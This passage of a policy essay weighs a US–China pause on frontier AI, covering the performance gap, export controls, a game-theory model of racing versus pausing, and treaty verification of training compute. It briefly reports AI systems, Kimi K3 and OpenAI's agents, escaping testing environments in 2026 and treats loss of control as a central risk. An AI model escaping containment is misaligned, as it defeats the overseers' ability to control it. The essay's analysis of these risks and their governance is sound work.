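The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at only 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 per cent. These figures compare performance rather than time, and a small difference on an easy test can hide a large one on a hard test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 on one set of competition maths problems, but they scored 44 and 78 when the task was to rewrite software in a different programming language. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model came out only about two months behind.

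The most reasonable estimate seems to be that Chinese companies trail American ones by six to eight months, at least in released models. A one-year American pause would therefore give them time to catch up. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months.

But catching up is easier than taking the lead. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. If the accusation is right, an American pause would also deprive those companies of newer models to learn from. Analysts told Osmonbekov that copying was not the only explanation for China's progress, so losing those models would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

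#### Export controls and conditions

The United States can try to extend its lead by denying China chips. Ahmed lists export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, but Osmonbekov describes the same developers catching up despite having less computing power, by using it more efficiently. Both can be true because a chip shortage slows a company but also gives it a strong reason to economise. Export controls may gain months for a pause, but they also antagonise the Chinese government, whose agreement a lasting halt requires.

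A conditional pause, like Forsberg's bilateral freeze, gives nobody the lead, but the condition has to cover more than two countries. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Everyone would also need a way to check that the others had stopped.

#### Could a country gain by stopping?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that each country does better by continuing to race, whatever its rival does. Supporters of the race objection often assume this. The paper uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to model two countries that each decide whether to race or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but brings a 15 per cent risk of losing control of it, which would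 harm both countries.

An example with made-up odds shows how the argument works. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −5. Evenly matched countries each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but a country that races while the other pauses has a 90 per cent chance. The table gives the average result for one country.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 0.50 | −0.58 |
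| This country races | 0.09 | −0.33 |

If its rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too, because the risk of catastrophe outweighs the better chance of winning. If its rival races, most of the danger exists anyway, so the country races as well. Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each needs to trust the other to pause. With these odds, a joint pause is stable once a catastrophe is about twice as bad as a win is good. A country would pause while its rival raced only if a catastrophe were about 22 times as bad as a win is good.

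The result depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. If they put the risk at 1 per cent instead of 15, a catastrophe would have to be more than 40 times as bad for even a joint pause to be stable. Roussel and colleagues admit that the conditions for a moratorium look limited at present, but argue that concern is rising. The open letters and American polls they cite are weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

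In their model, closely matched countries are also the most tempted to race, which suggests that China's progress makes a pause harder to agree on. Accidents could make one easier, because a government has more reason to fear losing control when its own companies' systems escape. Khanna's letter reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, escaped a testing environment in August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents did.

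### What a treaty would ban and how inspectors would check

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead the treaty through a joint council and try to bring in every other country. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Under these limits, DeepSeek could not legally repeat the training of R1, its January 2025 model. People could keep using existing models.

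| What the treaty would restrict | How inspectors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Watch how chips are used in monitored buildings | The best technical methods are still experimental |
| Groups of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Search for existing chips and follow new ones from the factory | Small data centres are easy to hide |
| Research towards superintelligence | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Ideas leave few traces |

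Large data centres are hard to hide, and companies announce them publicly. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a sizeable town. Smaller sites are harder to detect, and for these Scher relies partly on most companies obeying a law that requires them to report their chips. A country that suspected another of concealing a data centre could demand an inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can for chemical plants.

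Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training apart from answering users' questions, which would remain legal. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, whereas chips that answer questions hardly need to. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into small groups of chips and restrict the connections between the groups, which would make training across them very slow but leave chatbots working much as before. Better methods of training over slow connections could defeat this. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the recorded work on their own chips and compare the results.

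Scher considers the research ban one of the plan's weakest points. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview many of them, but a small group could still work in secret. The treaty also relies on existing models being safe enough to run. If governments decided after the July break-in that some were not, they would have to restrict use as well as training, which would affect far more people.

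Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would first face diplomatic pressure, export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the offending project by other means, which in Scher's talk included destroying infrastructure. Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Barnett and Scher see the same danger in an alternative they examine, in which countries without a treaty slow AI development by threatening to sabotage one another.

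Finke recommends that a treaty last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. If a non-member started to catch up, members could then leave and resume development before it overtook them. This exit option would make the treaty easier to sign, but also easier to abandon when a rival made progress.

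### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has endorsed anything close to this. In November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm but set no limits on the technology. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries were expressing concern about AI as China closed the gap with the United States. That month, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios.

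Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Either government could make such a statement and still build more capable systems as fast as it can, much as members of Congress could vote for a nuclear freeze and then fund the MX missile.

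The incident channel may be more useful to campaigners than the slogans. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty introduced in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. If each government learned promptly when the other's companies lost control of a system, both would have better evidence of the danger and some practice in checking the other's reports.
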